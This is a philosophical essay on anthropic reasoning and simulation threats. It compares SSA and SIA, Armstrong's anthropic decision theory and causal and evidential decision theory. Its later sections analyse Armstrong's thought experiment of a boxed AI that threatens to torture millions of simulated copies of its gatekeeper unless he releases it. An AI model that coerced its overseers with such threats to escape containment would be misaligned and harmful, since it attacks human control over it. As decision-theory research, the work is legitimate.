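If Mara is selfish and torture is a thousand times as bad for her as losing the vault, she presses only if her probability of being a copy is above 1/1001. Under SSA, her doubt about the senders keeps that probability below the threshold, however many copies they threaten to make. Under SIA, eleven copies are enough to raise it above the threshold.

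Under SIA, the odds that Mara is a copy are *tN* to 1, so she presses when *tN* × *H* > *C*. The same inequality applies to pressure through concern, so under SIA a selfish Mara gives in at the same point as one who cares about every copy's pain as much as her own.

All this assumes that *t* stays fixed as *N* grows. If Mara applied a *leverage penalty*, which divides the prior probability of any claim to affect *N* people by about *N*, then *tN* would stay roughly constant and the extra copies would add almost nothing to the probability that she is one.

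### How secure is the cap?

The SSA formula depends on a narrow reference class. Suppose Mara instead counts all eight billion people alive as observers she might have been. One observer in eight billion is in her exact state of mind if the message is a bluff, and about a million in eight billion are if it is real. She is therefore nearly a million times more likely to find herself in that state if the threat is real, and her credence in being a copy is 0.99, as under SIA. Her credence is still capped, because the share of observers in her state can't exceed one, but the cap is now above 99.999%.

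The arguments in *Anthropic Bias* seem to support a wide reference class. Bostrom includes people of different centuries, genes and genders. He also makes a strong case for including anyone whose state you can't tell from your own, since leaving them out would mean giving no credence to being one of them. He excludes rocks because they can't wonder which room they are in. His borderline cases include chimpanzees, people who have never heard of the experiment, and superintelligent computers. The choice of class makes no difference in many problems, but it does when the hypotheses imply different numbers of observers, as they do in a simulation threat.

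If Mara insists on the narrow class, she faces a standard objection. In it, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in white rooms either way. On heads, one of them gets a red jacket and nine get blue, and on tails all ten get red. You see that yours is red, which should clearly make you favour tails by ten to one. But if your class contains only people in your present state, everyone in it has a red jacket however the coin landed, so you learn nothing. An online defence of the narrow class, *Is God's coin toss with equal numbers a counterexample to mrcSSA?*, replies that before you looked at your jacket, the people in your state were everyone in a white room, and that if you use that class and then update on the colour in the ordinary way, you get the right answer.

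I think this defends the narrow class against the jacket example, but it raises the question of how far back Mara should start. If she starts from before she had noticed anything about herself, her class is all eight billion people again.

The cap is also weaker if the universe is very large, even if it is finite. Bostrom (2006) writes in *Quantity of experience* that cosmological data suggest the universe is quite likely infinite, in which case every possible human brain state occurs somewhere. But suppose there are only a hundred million planets with a Mara reading this message, and the senders mean it on one planet in ten thousand. Then there are a hundred million originals and ten billion copies, all in the same world, and indifference alone makes Mara 99% confident that she is a copy. Her doubt about the senders protects her only if it concerns something that doesn't vary from planet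 to planet, such as whether a computer program can have experiences.

### Is SIA too credulous?

Bostrom's main objection to SIA in *Anthropic Bias* closely resembles a simulation threat. He changes the *Incubator* thought experiment so that heads produces a million observers but has only a one in a thousand chance of coming up. Under SIA, a man in the dark should still be about 99.9% sure of heads. Bostrom finds this wrong, because the man observes nothing that would be surprising if he were the only person there.

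He makes the same point with a story about physicists preparing a simple experiment to decide between their two remaining theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, since the theory with more observers is about a trillion times more likely to be true. If one theory implies infinitely many observers, SIA makes it certain, provided it had a prior probability above zero. A threatener could exploit this by claiming infinitely many copies. A target who followed SIA and gave the claim any positive prior would have to be certain that she was one of them.

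Bostrom describes a situation in which SIA would be right. A messenger picks someone at random from all *possible* observers, checks whether that person exists, and reports that he does. The report is evidence for a world with many observers because the messenger could have found that the person didn't exist. Mara's situation is different because she could never have discovered that she didn't exist.

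SIA's defenders answer that the alternatives are worse. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024) compares a world that will only ever contain 100 billion people with one that will contain 100 quadrillion. You are among the first 100 billion, which was certain in the small world but had a one-in-a-million chance in the large one. Without SIA, this is overwhelming evidence that few people will follow you (the *doomsday argument*). With SIA, the large world starts out a million times more likely, which cancels that evidence.

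The paper's stranger cases involve chance events that haven't happened yet. In one, from Bostrom, Adam and Eve know that they are the first humans and that any child of theirs will lead to billions of descendants. They firmly intend to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Without SIA, Adam should confidently expect the deer, since otherwise he would be extraordinarily early in human history. One can try to avoid this by keeping future people out of the reference class. The paper's reply uses an Adam who doesn't yet know that he is first. If larger worlds are no more likely to contain him, learning that he is early is still evidence for the smaller ones.

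A version of this happens to Mara if she uses SSA with the narrow class and then sees the blue door that marks the original. Her credence that the threat is real drops from one in ten thousand to about one in ten billion, although she has learned nothing about the senders' equipment or character. Under SIA, it drops from 99% to one in ten thousand, which is where it started. Both assumptions therefore give her a startling credence at some point, SIA before she knows whether she is the original and SSA afterwards.

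These oddities aren't equally harmful to someone facing a threat. SSA makes Mara too sure that the threat is a bluff, but only when she no longer fears for herself, while SIA can lead her to lose the vault. This difference isn't evidence against SIA. Rejecting SIA may not help her much, though, unless she is completely confident that it is wrong. If she gives it a 1% chance of being right and averages over the two theories, her credence in being a copy is about 1%, ten times her threshold for pressing.

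### What counts as one more copy?

So far *N* has only been the number stated in the message. Suppose the senders have one program that simulates Mara in her room and run it on a million computers with identical inputs, so every run goes through the same states. Have they made a million people who can suffer, or one?

Bostrom calls the two answers *Duplication* and *Unification*. Under Duplication, two brains in identical states have two streams of experience that feel exactly alike, while under Unification they have only one. He separates this from the question of how many *persons* there are, since one person might have two experiences at once, or two persons might share one.

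He argues for Duplication partly on moral grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, and torturing someone would be less wrong if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed elsewhere. In an infinite universe, where every brain state occurs anyway, nobody could cause any pain or pleasure. In a 2008 mailing-list discussion of the paper, a critic signing as Bruno called this last step "wishful thinking". Bruno thought ethics could still make sense even though every experience occurs, because some histories are more common than others.

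Bruno has a point, since a conclusion can be morally awful and still true. Bostrom's other argument is harder to dismiss this way. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers get a reading of 3.1 through illusion or freak accident, even though the true figure is 2.7. The reading of 2.7 is good evidence because far more observers get it when it is correct than when it is not. If identical experiences merged into one, each possible experience of either reading would occur exactly once whatever the true temperature was, so the reading would not be evidence for either figure.

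Bostrom found only one explicit defence of Unification in the literature, by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same inputs. Surgeons swap small matching parts of the brains, one pair at a time, until all the matter has changed places. You seem to cross the table at no particular moment, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity. At every stage there are two lumps of brain matter, and a believer in Duplication can say that each has its own experience, however we decide which brain is which.

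If Unification is true, there is one experience of reading the message whether or not the senders are bluffing. So if Mara counts experiences, the million identical runs don't raise her credence that the threat is real, which stays at one in ten thousand even under SIA. Concern for the copies also puts less pressure on her, because a million identical tortures amount to one.

The senders could easily get around this by giving each simulated Mara a slightly different itch or stray thought. The runs would then be different experiences, and Mara still couldn't tell from her own itch whether she was the original. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal 2006) presents an approach that doesn't use reference classes. These differences also matter there, because Mara updates on the fact that *someone* has precisely her memories and sensations. If the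 copies are exact, that fact is no more likely if the threat is real than if it is a bluff, so her credence that the threat is real stays at *t*. If the copies differ in random details, a million of them give about a million more chances for someone to have exactly her experience, and the result is close to SIA's.

### When one run becomes two

Duplication leaves open what makes two runs of a program separate. Bostrom assumes that a suitable program would have experiences, and imagines one running on a computer made of copper wire. He imagines drawing a plane lengthwise through every wire and component, sliding a thin sheet of insulation in along it, and then moving the halves apart. This produces two computers and, if Duplication is true, two streams of experience. Drawing the plane changes nothing, and the halves are already independent before anyone moves them, so the second stream must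 begin when the insulation goes in. From then on, the halves would respond separately if someone gave them different inputs, even if nobody ever does.

By this standard, the amount of hardware is a poor guide to *N*. If the senders duplicate every logic gate but merge the signals again after each one, they have one simulated Mara on twice the equipment, because neither set of gates can carry out a computation on its own. But they could double the number of Maras without writing new code by insulating the two halves of an existing machine from each other.

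*N* may not be a whole number. Bostrom considers a computer whose parts respond correctly only with some probability, but which, by luck, runs a whole program without an error. If the parts were perfectly reliable, there would be one experience, and if they behaved at random, there would be none. He finds it implausible that the experience vanishes at some exact degree of unreliability, and suggests that its *quantity* falls smoothly, so that a machine might produce 0.85 of a mind. The pain would not feel milder, but there would be less of it, in the sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do. He also allows that one could call it indeterminate whether such a machine runs the program at all.

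This makes little difference when *N* is large. If each of the senders' million machines were unreliable enough to count as half a mind, *N* would be 500,000, and Mara's credence under SIA that she is a copy would fall from 99% to 98%.

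## Does the threat work on someone who does not care about copies?

Before the letter arrives, Elga's Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to any duplicates. He says "Tough luck for him" about a duplicate that wrongly thinks it is Dr. Evil.

Dr. Evil's remark "I don't care about duplicates" protects him only if he would not care about being tortured himself on learning that he was the duplicate. The remark can mean that he cares only about himself or that he cares only about the man on the moon. While he was certain that he was the man on the moon, he had no reason to distinguish the two. Once he thinks he may be Dup, he has to care about what the Force will do to Dup if he cares about himself, because he may be the one who feels it.

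Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, makes a similar distinction with two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. They want different things because "my country" refers to a different country for each of them. Selfish copies also want different things, since each wants everything for "me" and the word refers to a different person each time.

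### Five things Mara might want

When Mara reads the message, she may care about herself, whether she is the original or a copy. She may care only about the original, even if she learns that she is a copy. She may care only about the women who share her memories, including herself. She may care about everyone equally. Or she may be devoted to a goal that she can reach only from outside the simulation, such as keeping the real vault shut.

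The table shows each kind of pressure separately. In the case of concern, Mara knows that she is the original and that pressing her button would spare the copies. In the case of doubt, she doesn't know whether she is the original or a copy, and the senders will punish each copy for that copy's own refusal.

| What Mara cares about | Pressure through concern | Pressure through doubt |
|---|---|---|
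| Herself, whoever she is | None. Other people will feel the pain. | Yes. If she is a copy, she will feel the pain. |
| The original only | None. Copies don't count. | None. If she is a copy, her own pain doesn't count either. |
| All her copies | Yes, and it grows with the number of copies. | Yes. If she is a copy, refusing hurts someone she cares about. |
| Everyone equally | Yes, but she also counts what opening the vault does to everyone else. | Yes, with the same reservation. |
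| A goal outside the simulation | None, unless the copies' welfare is part of the goal. | None. A copy's button can't help or harm the goal. |

Caring about more people doesn't always make someone easier to threaten. If the vault holds a city's supply of antibiotics, a Mara who cares only about her copies complies, but an impartial Mara may refuse because she also cares about the patients who need the drugs.

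Loyalty to the original gives complete protection, but only if it is nearly perfect. Suppose there are 99 copies, Mara is sure the senders are honest, and torture is a thousand times as bad as losing the vault. By indifference, she is 99% sure that she is a copy. If losing the vault counts as a loss of 1, a loyal Mara expects to lose 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 by pressing and nothing by refusing, so she refuses. A self-interested Mara expects to lose 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 by refusing, so she presses.

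Now suppose the loyal Mara is slightly selfish. If she is a copy, she gives her own pain a weight of *w*, where a fully selfish woman would give it 1. Her loss from refusing is now 990*w*, which is more than 0.01 once *w* exceeds about one in 99,000. With a single copy, the threshold is one in a thousand. Someone who says she would care only about the original should ask herself whether her own agony would really matter so little to her.

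### "If I am a copy, my choice doesn't matter"

One tempting reply to a simulation threat is that Mara can decide without estimating any probabilities. If she is a copy, her button can't release anyone. Her choice matters only if she is the original, so she should decide as if she were, and refuse.

This is often a good way to reason. A voter who wants only to affect the result can ignore every case in which one vote changes nothing and think only about a tie. For the same reason, a Mara who cares only about keeping the vault shut can refuse, however sure she is that she is a copy. A Mara loyal to the original can use the argument too.

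The argument fails for a self-interested Mara. If she is a copy, pressing her button won't open the vault or release anyone, but it will stop the senders from hurting her. The argument fails for the same reason if she cares about all her copies or about everyone, although an impartial Mara may find that the small chance of doing great damage outside outweighs the large chance of sparing one copy.

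If the senders have tied the harm to the original's button alone, a copy can't protect herself by pressing, and the argument seems to work even if Mara is self-interested. But this assumes that the choice made in one room has no bearing on the choices made in the others. The online essay *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes the updateless view this way: "You're all your copies at once." If Mara and her copies think alike, the same reasoning will lead them all to press or all to refuse, including the one whose button works. A self-interested Mara who sees her choice this way again has a reason to press. A Mara devoted to the vault still refuses, but now because she thinks her choice helps to settle what the original does, even if she is a copy.

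### Choosing without deciding who you probably are

Armstrong builds a theory on these linked choices. He starts from the premise that choosing between SSA and SIA doesn't settle what to do. An evidential reasoner who uses SSA generally makes the same choices as a causal reasoner who uses SIA, so one can't infer a person's probabilities from her behaviour. *Anthropic decision theory* therefore uses the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds instead of probabilities for who or where one is, together with what the agents want and the fact that identical agents choose alike.

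In his main example, one person wakes up if a fair coin lands heads, and two identical people wake up if it lands tails. (Bostrom's *Incubator* has heads and tails the other way round.) Each person who wakes can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. What is the most she should pay for it?

Suppose she cares about the total welfare of her copies. If everyone pays *x*, heads brings one loss of *x* and tails brings two gains of 1 − *x*. The expected total is

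½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2,

so she should buy at any price below £2/3. If she cares about their average welfare instead, the two gains on tails count as one, the expected value is ½ − *x*, and she should stop at £1/2. The first woman bets as if she accepted SIA, and the second as if she accepted SSA, but they needn't disagree about any fact.

Selfishness is harder to define than altruism. Armstrong calls the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads only one of them exists, and each is equally likely. A *physically selfish* Beauty puts no value on a heads world that contains only Snow White. She therefore loses *x* with probability ¼, gains 1 − *x* with probability ½, and pays up to £2/3. A *psychologically selfish* Beauty regards whoever exists on heads as herself, because that person has exactly her mind. She loses *x* with probability ½ and pays up to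 £1/2. Both kinds of Beauty ignore Snow White on tails, and both agree with everyday selfishness when there are no copies.

Armstrong derives these prices from three principles. First, an agent can commit herself to a later decision, unless her later self forgets the commitment or has different preferences. Second, how a situation came about makes no difference if the agents, choices, probabilities and consequences are the same. Third, agents should choose alike in any two situations that have the same possible combinations of linked choices and the same payoffs for each agent. Only the selfish cases need the third principle, which is the most open to doubt. Armstrong concedes that causal decision theorists could object that it brings in evidential reasoning, but he replies that even they would want others, and their own future copies, to follow it.

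He generalises linked choices to agents who aren't identical. A *linking* restricts which combinations of decisions two agents could reach, and it is *self-confirming* if they make it true by both believing it. For identical agents, "We will choose alike" is self-confirming, but "We will choose differently" is not, because both would act on that belief in the same way. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, and then chooses what is best given that linking.

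Armstrong had described the boxed AI the year before, but his paper contains no threats. The kinds of agent and the coupon prices in the next table are his, and the last column applies his method to Mara. *t*, *N*, *H* and *C* mean the same as in the earlier formulas, and all the women make the same choice.

| What the agent cares about | Highest coupon price | When Mara presses |
|---|---|---|
| A cause, and nobody's welfare | £2/3 | Never, if the cause needs the vault shut |
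| Total welfare of her copies | £2/3 | *tNH* > *C* |
| Average welfare of her copies | £1/2 | *qH* > (1 − *q*)*C*, where *q* = *tN* / (*N* + 1) |
| Herself, psychologically selfish | £1/2 | Same as for average welfare |
| Herself, physically selfish | £2/3 | Same as for total welfare |

Total welfare gives the same inequality that SIA gave a selfish Mara, and average welfare gives the same one as SSA. Suppose there is a one in ten thousand chance that the threat is real, there would be a million copies, and the torture is a thousand times as bad as losing the vault. If Mara adds up her copies' welfare, she expects refusal to be 100,000 times as bad as losing the vault, so she presses, but if she averages it, she expects refusal to be about a tenth as bad, so she refuses. Two selfish people who agree about the senders can therefore respond in opposite ways because they disagree about what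 counts as their own interest.

An agent devoted to a cause bets on the coupon as an altruist would, because both copies' winnings go to the cause. Unlike the altruist, she has no reason to give in to a threat to hurt her copies, because their pain does not harm the cause.

For the selfish women, the last column assumes that every position counts equally. The coupon problem doesn't need this assumption, because on tails both people gain the same amount and neither has to ask which one she is. In Mara's case, if everyone presses, the original loses the vault and the copies escape torture, so a selfish woman needs some way to weigh those two positions against each other. (The physically selfish woman also counts the positions that would be empty if the senders were bluffing.) Equal weighting comes close to bringing back Elga's indifference principle as a rule about values, and someone who rejected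 the principle as a rule about belief could reject it here too. The formulas for total and average welfare don't need this assumption.

Averaging also gives Mara less protection if she cares about people other than her copies. Armstrong shows that as an averager includes more bystanders, the most she will pay for the coupon rises from £1/2 towards £2/3. Likewise, if Mara averages over all eight billion people, she responds to the threat almost exactly as if she were adding up their welfare. A wide reference class had the same effect on SSA.

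Armstrong's approach gives someone in Mara's position a way to choose even if the dispute between SSA and SIA never ends. His view that probability is the wrong tool here is harder to accept. In ten minutes, either something terrible will happen to Mara or nothing will, and it seems natural for her to ask how likely the terrible thing is.

### Could someone learn to care only about the original?

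A selfish person who expects someone to copy him might try to become loyal to the original, since that loyalty defeats both kinds of pressure. He has to do so before the copying. Once Dr. Evil has read the letter, he has no selfish reason to adopt a preference that would lead him to refuse, because he may be the copy who suffers for refusing.

Whether a copy would keep the preference depends on how the original's mind represents it. Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* describes three ways to design a selfish agent. The first agent values what it perceives. The second has a fixed goal that includes a detailed description of the agent as it was when it was built. The third starts out caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

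These designs respond differently to copying. If Mara is the first kind of agent, her copy cares about the copy's own perceptions, and the threat works by making Mara doubt whether she is the original. If she is the second kind, and the description is specific enough to pick out the original, the copy inherits that description and cares about the original. If she is the third kind, she and her copy care about each other while they read the same message, because they have observed the same things. They stop once their observations differ, for example when Mara sees a blue door and the copy sees a red one. Until then, the senders can exploit Mara's concern for the copy as well as her doubt, even though she would seem perfectly selfish in ordinary life.

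A comment under the post compares a selfish preference to a number that tells a computer where in its memory to find some data. On a machine with different files, the number no longer leads to the same data. Similarly, the word "me" in a copied mind refers to the copy, while a description like "the man who has lived on the moon since March" still refers to Dr. Evil.

Wei Dai points out that people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains, so they don't start out as the second kind of agent. They might turn themselves into it, but doing so thoroughly enough may be hard. Dup has Dr. Evil's nervous system as well as his resolutions, so torture will hurt him just as much. With only one copy and the stakes used above, Dr. Evil gives in if he minds his own pain even a thousandth as much as a selfish man would.

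It isn't clear that a selfish person would want the change, either. Another comment describes an egoist who is about to be copied. Afterwards, one of the two will choose between one unit of pleasure for himself and two units for the other. Before the copying, the egoist wants the chooser to pick the two units for the other, because he anticipates both futures as his own. But if the chooser is still an egoist, he will take the one unit for himself. So the egoist has a reason to make himself care about *both* successors before the copying, which would leave him open to pressure through his concern for a copy. Only an egoist who expects to live on solely as the original has a selfish reason to become loyal to the original.

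Armstrong's principle about commitments doesn't solve this problem, because it excludes later selves with different preferences, which he says include selfish copies. Dr. Evil can resolve today never to surrender, but a Dup who wakes up selfish has no reason to honour a resolution that serves somebody else.

### Is the copy really you?

Dr. Evil might try to escape the threat by arguing that no duplicate could be him. *Psychological continuity* theories hold that a person survives wherever his memories and personality carry on. *Identity and the Copying of Minds* (Pruss, 2006) describes the standard case, in which someone copies a person's mind into another brain and destroys the first brain. The person survives in the new body, provided that nobody made other copies. In a simulation threat, the original is still alive, so this case doesn't show that he survives as the copy. Theories that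 base identity on the continuity of the body give an even clearer answer, that Dup isn't Dr. Evil because he has a new body.

What these theories imply about who he was yesterday doesn't help the man reading the letter, because he is worried about the next ten minutes. If he is Dup, the man the Force will torture has his body and his mind, and so is his future self on both kinds of theory. He can accept that Dup never grew up as an evil mastermind and still fear the torture, because he may be Dup.

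Theories of identity matter more before the copying, when someone is deciding whether to fear for a copy that doesn't exist yet. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the right sort of psychological continuity is what matters in survival, not identity, and that a person who divides in two can have it with both of the resulting people. Someone who accepts this has a reason to care about a future copy much as he cares about himself, and so less reason to want to be loyal only to the original. Armstrong thinks it makes more sense to start from what people value and let that settle which future people they count as themselves.

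A person who cares about copies may still deny that a million of them matter a million times as much as one. In another post, *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai asks readers to imagine that their whole world is a simulation running in a hundred identical copies, and that the people running it are short of money. They can either shut down 99 copies for certain or take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all hundred and a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of surviving copies is one either way. Wei Dai prefers the certain option and guesses that most people would too. He concludes that, intuitively, extra identical copies add little value. Even if each copy has its own separate experience, two identical experiences might not be worth twice as much as one.

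If pain works the same way, a Mara who cares about her copies presses when roughly *tH* > *C*, no matter how many identical copies there are, so the senders gain little by making more. One commenter accepts this and thinks torturing fifty synchronized copies is no different from torturing one.

But people may choose the certain option because they want at least one copy of their world to survive, not because they think the other 99 are worth little. Another commenter adds a second organisation to the example, one that is certain to keep fifty more copies running. The gamble then can't wipe everyone out, and it seems more reasonable to be indifferent between the two options. Pain has no comparable threshold, since wanting a world to survive doesn't imply that a second copy's agony matters less once one copy is in agony.

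## What do causal and evidential decision theory tell a gatekeeper threatened by a boxed AI?

Armstrong's boxed AI threatens its gatekeeper, Dave, in three lines on a crude text terminal. Dave has spoken to the AI once before, for three seconds, to ask about the weather. This time he has listened for twenty seconds without letting it out, and he is about to leave for a snack when it makes the threat as a last argument.

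The boxed AI tells Dave, its gatekeeper, that if he doesn't let it out, it will create several million perfect conscious copies of him inside itself and torture each one for a thousand subjective years. It adds that every copy will start in the situation Dave was in five minutes ago and relive his experiences since then, and that it will torture only the copies that decide not to let it out. It then asks, "How certain are you, Dave, that you're really outside the box right now?"

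The opening line works only on Dave's concern for the copies, and the five-minute replay adds doubt about whether he is one of them. In a note under the story, Armstrong also asked readers to consider an AI that they know to be trustworthy because of how it was designed. In that case Dave can't dismiss the threat as a bluff. (Whether a computer in a box could do any of this is a separate question.)

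### When do the copies exist?

The story leaves the timing unclear. The AI says that it *will* create copies if Dave refuses, but its closing question suggests that they may exist already. Dave's reasons depend on which of these is true, so it helps to separate three versions of the threat:

- *Late copies*: the AI makes no copies unless Dave refuses.
- *Running copies*: the copies exist before the AI speaks, and it will hurt each copy that refuses.
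- *Doomed copies*: the AI makes copies if Dave refuses, and hurts them whatever they answer.

If the gatekeeper might be a running copy of himself, and cares only about what his own answer causes, he has a selfish reason to release the AI only if agreeing would save that copy from harm.

### Copies that are already running

Suppose Dave cares about everyone equally, including copies. *N*, *t* and *H* mean the same as in Mara's case, and *C* is now the loss if the original releases the AI. The original doesn't protect a copy that refuses by releasing the AI.

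Someone judging from outside, before anyone has read the message, would compare two rules for people in Dave's position. If they all release the AI, the loss is *C*, whether or not the AI was bluffing. If they all refuse, the expected loss is *t* × *N* × *H*. Releasing is the better rule when *tNH* > *C*.

A causal Dave considers only the effects of his own answer. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a causal agent in a similar position, who can influence either the real choice or the simulation but never both. If Dave is the original, releasing the AI causes a loss of *C*. If he is a copy, agreeing to release it saves one copy from *H*. He weights each effect by how likely he is to be in that position. Under SIA, the odds that he is a copy are *tN* to 1, so he releases when *tNH* > *C*. Under SSA with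 the narrow reference class (everyone in his present state of mind), his credence in being a copy is *tN* / (*N* + 1), so he releases when *tNH* > (*N* + 1 − *tN*)*C*.

If Dave follows evidential decision theory, he treats his own answer as evidence of what everyone in his position answers. He therefore expects a loss of *C* if he releases the AI, and *N* suffering copies if he refuses and the threat is real. The only probability he needs is his credence that the threat is real. Under SSA this credence is *t*, and he releases when *tNH* > *C*. Under SIA it is *t*(*N* + 1) / (1 + *tN*), and he releases when *t*(*N* + 1)*NH* > (1 + *tN*)*C*.

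Suppose the AI threatens to torture a million copies of the gatekeeper, and there is a one in ten thousand chance that the threat is real. Suppose also that the torture of one copy counts as a harm of 1.

| How Dave decides | He releases when | He releases if *C* is below | *C* = 1,000 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging from outside | *tNH* > *C* | 100 | Refuse | Release |
| CDT with SIA | *tNH* > *C* | 100 | Refuse | Release |
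| EDT with SSA | *tNH* > *C* | 100 | Refuse | Release |
| CDT with SSA | *tNH* > (*N* + 1 − *tN*)*C* | 0.0001 | Refuse | Refuse |
| EDT with SIA | *t*(*N* + 1)*NH* > (1 + *tN*)*C* | 990,100 | Release | Release |

If releasing the AI is as bad as torturing a thousand copies of him, Dave should release it only under evidential decision theory with the self-indication assumption. If releasing it is as bad as torturing ten, he should refuse only under causal decision theory with the self-sampling assumption.

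The four combinations disagree only because the AI might be bluffing. If *t* is 1, as it would be for an AI that Dave knows to be honest and able to do what it says, they all give the same rule, which is to release when *NH* > *C*. So if the AI is trustworthy, as in Armstrong's note, the dispute between SSA and SIA also doesn't matter for running copies.

The combinations also agree if releasing the AI is bad enough. The copies can suffer at most *N* × *H*, so if *C* is larger than that, Dave should refuse even if he is certain that the threat is real. Suppose the AI would kill all eight billion people, and a copy's thousand years of torture is as bad as a hundred deaths. Then *C* is 80 million times *H*, and a threat to several million copies isn't nearly enough to justify releasing the AI. An impartial gatekeeper who expects the AI to kill everyone can refuse without settling any of these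 questions.

### Counting the copies twice

An outside observer would count the number of copies once, because a million copies can suffer a million times as much as one. An impartial Dave can account for that number in two ways. Under SIA, he can become more confident that he is a copy because there would be so many of them. Under EDT, he can treat his answer as deciding what happens to all of them. Either method alone gives him the same rule as the outside observer.

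Combining EDT with SIA counts the copies twice. In the example, SIA first raises the probability that the threat is real from one in ten thousand to 99%, because a real threat would mean a million more people in Dave's position. EDT then multiplies that 99% by the million copies his refusal seems to condemn. CDT with SSA gives the number of copies too little weight, because Dave's credence in being a copy can't rise above one in ten thousand and he counts only one copy's pain.

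Armstrong cited the match between the two good combinations as one reason to set these probabilities aside. The general idea comes from work on the *Sleeping Beauty problem*. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her once, and on tails they wake her twice, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. *Thirders* say that when she wakes, her confidence that the coin landed heads should be one third, and *halfers* say it should be one half. Cooper and colleagues note that a general version of the thirders' rule is also called SIA. SSA with the narrow class gives one half.

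Briggs (2010) argued that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. One reason is that a bookmaker can exploit the other two combinations with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that a person accepts one at a time, knowing all the terms, and that together guarantee a loss.

In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock devised a set of bets that guarantees a loss for a causal halfer. On Sunday, before she falls asleep, Beauty takes a bet that pays her £15 on tails and costs her £15 on heads. Each time she wakes, she takes another that pays her £10 on heads and costs her £10 on tails. Both bets look fair to her, and a few extra pence would persuade her to accept them. On heads she loses £15 and wins back £10. On tails she wins £15 but loses £10 twice, because she takes the second bet on both wakings. Either way she loses £5 overall. An evidential halfer avoids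 this by refusing the second bet, because she realises that if she accepts it now, she accepts it at every waking, and so she weighs a gain of £10 against a loss of £20.

Briggs added a Dutch book against an evidential thirder, who makes the same mistake Dave makes when he combines EDT with SIA. On Sunday, Beauty bets £15 on heads at even odds. Each time she wakes, the bookmaker offers her a bet that costs her £20 on heads and pays her £5 on tails. She thinks tails is twice as likely as heads because tails means two wakings, and she counts the £5 twice for the same reason. The bet therefore seems fair to her, with a one-third chance of losing £20 and a two-thirds chance of winning £10. On heads she wins £15 and loses £20, and on tails she loses £15 and wins £10, so she again loses £5 either way.

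These arguments don't settle which combination is rational. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, described a variant in which evidential reasoners lose money whether they are halfers or thirders. The variant requires them to treat an act as evidence of what they would do with different but "symmetric" information, as well as with exactly the same information. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* argues that a halfer whom a bookmaker can exploit in this way is not thereby irrational, so someone could still defend CDT with SSA. Philosophers also still disagree about the credences themselves. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, imagines that Beauty dreams, and argues that her credence in heads should be one half during the dream but fall below one half after she learns that someone has woken her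 today.

A gatekeeper can check his credences and decision theory by comparing the choice they imply with the one he would have wanted from outside the situation. This is more useful than asking whether a bookmaker could exploit him. If he would have wanted everyone in his position to refuse, but his credences and decision theory together imply that he should release the AI, he has probably counted something twice.

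### When the copies' choices depend on each other

The combinations that count the copies once aren't always equally good guides. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study games in which a player can't tell which of several decision points she has reached, in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. They restate a result of Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), which builds on work by Piccione and Rubinstein. A strategy that is best before the game begins is always acceptable to an evidential player who uses a form of halving, and anything acceptable to her is also acceptable to a causal thirder. But a causal thirder can accept strategies that the evidential player rejects, and can be content with one that is far from the best.

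This could happen to Dave if the threat were slightly different and the AI would spare the copies only if every one of them agreed to release it. The numbers are as before, and releasing the AI is as bad as torturing a thousand copies. From outside, refusing is better, because it has an expected loss of 100 instead of 1,000. But if a causal Dave who uses SIA expects all the others to release the AI, he will release it too. He is 99% sure that he is a copy, and he thinks that his refusal alone would cause a million copies to be tortured. Everyone else who reasons as he does also releases it. If he had expected the others to refuse, he would have refused too, since one copy's agreement would save nobody.

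Both patterns are stable because, in each one, Dave does the best he can given what he expects the other copies to do. Causal decision theory doesn't determine which pattern he should expect. An evidential Dave who uses SSA compares only two outcomes, everyone releasing the AI and everyone refusing, and chooses to refuse. Under the original threat, the AI punishes each copy only for its own answer, so a causal Dave's best answer is the same whatever he expects the other copies to do.

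### Copies made only after a refusal

Some readers of Armstrong's story replied that Dave must be outside the box, because the AI will make copies of him only if he refuses, and he hasn't refused yet.

This is right if the AI would make the copies after the refusal and start hurting them at once. The copies would never face Dave's decision, so anyone still deciding must be the original. This holds under both SSA and SIA, and under both CDT and EDT, so the threat can't pressure Dave by making him doubt that he is the original. An impartial Dave may still care about the copies his refusal would create, and he releases the AI when *tNH* > *C*.

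The replay makes the argument unreliable, because a copy made after the refusal also sees an AI that seems to be waiting for an answer. The copy can therefore wrongly conclude that no copies exist yet.

With the replay, a causal Dave's credence that he is outside depends on what he expects to do, and either expectation gives him a reason to do the opposite. If he is sure that he will release the AI, he can infer that the original released it, so no copies exist and he is outside. Refusing then seems better, because it avoids releasing the AI, and any copies the AI creates should be safe, since he expects them to agree to release it. If he is sure that he will refuse, there may be a million copies and he may be one of them. He should then release the AI when *C* is 10 and he uses SIA.

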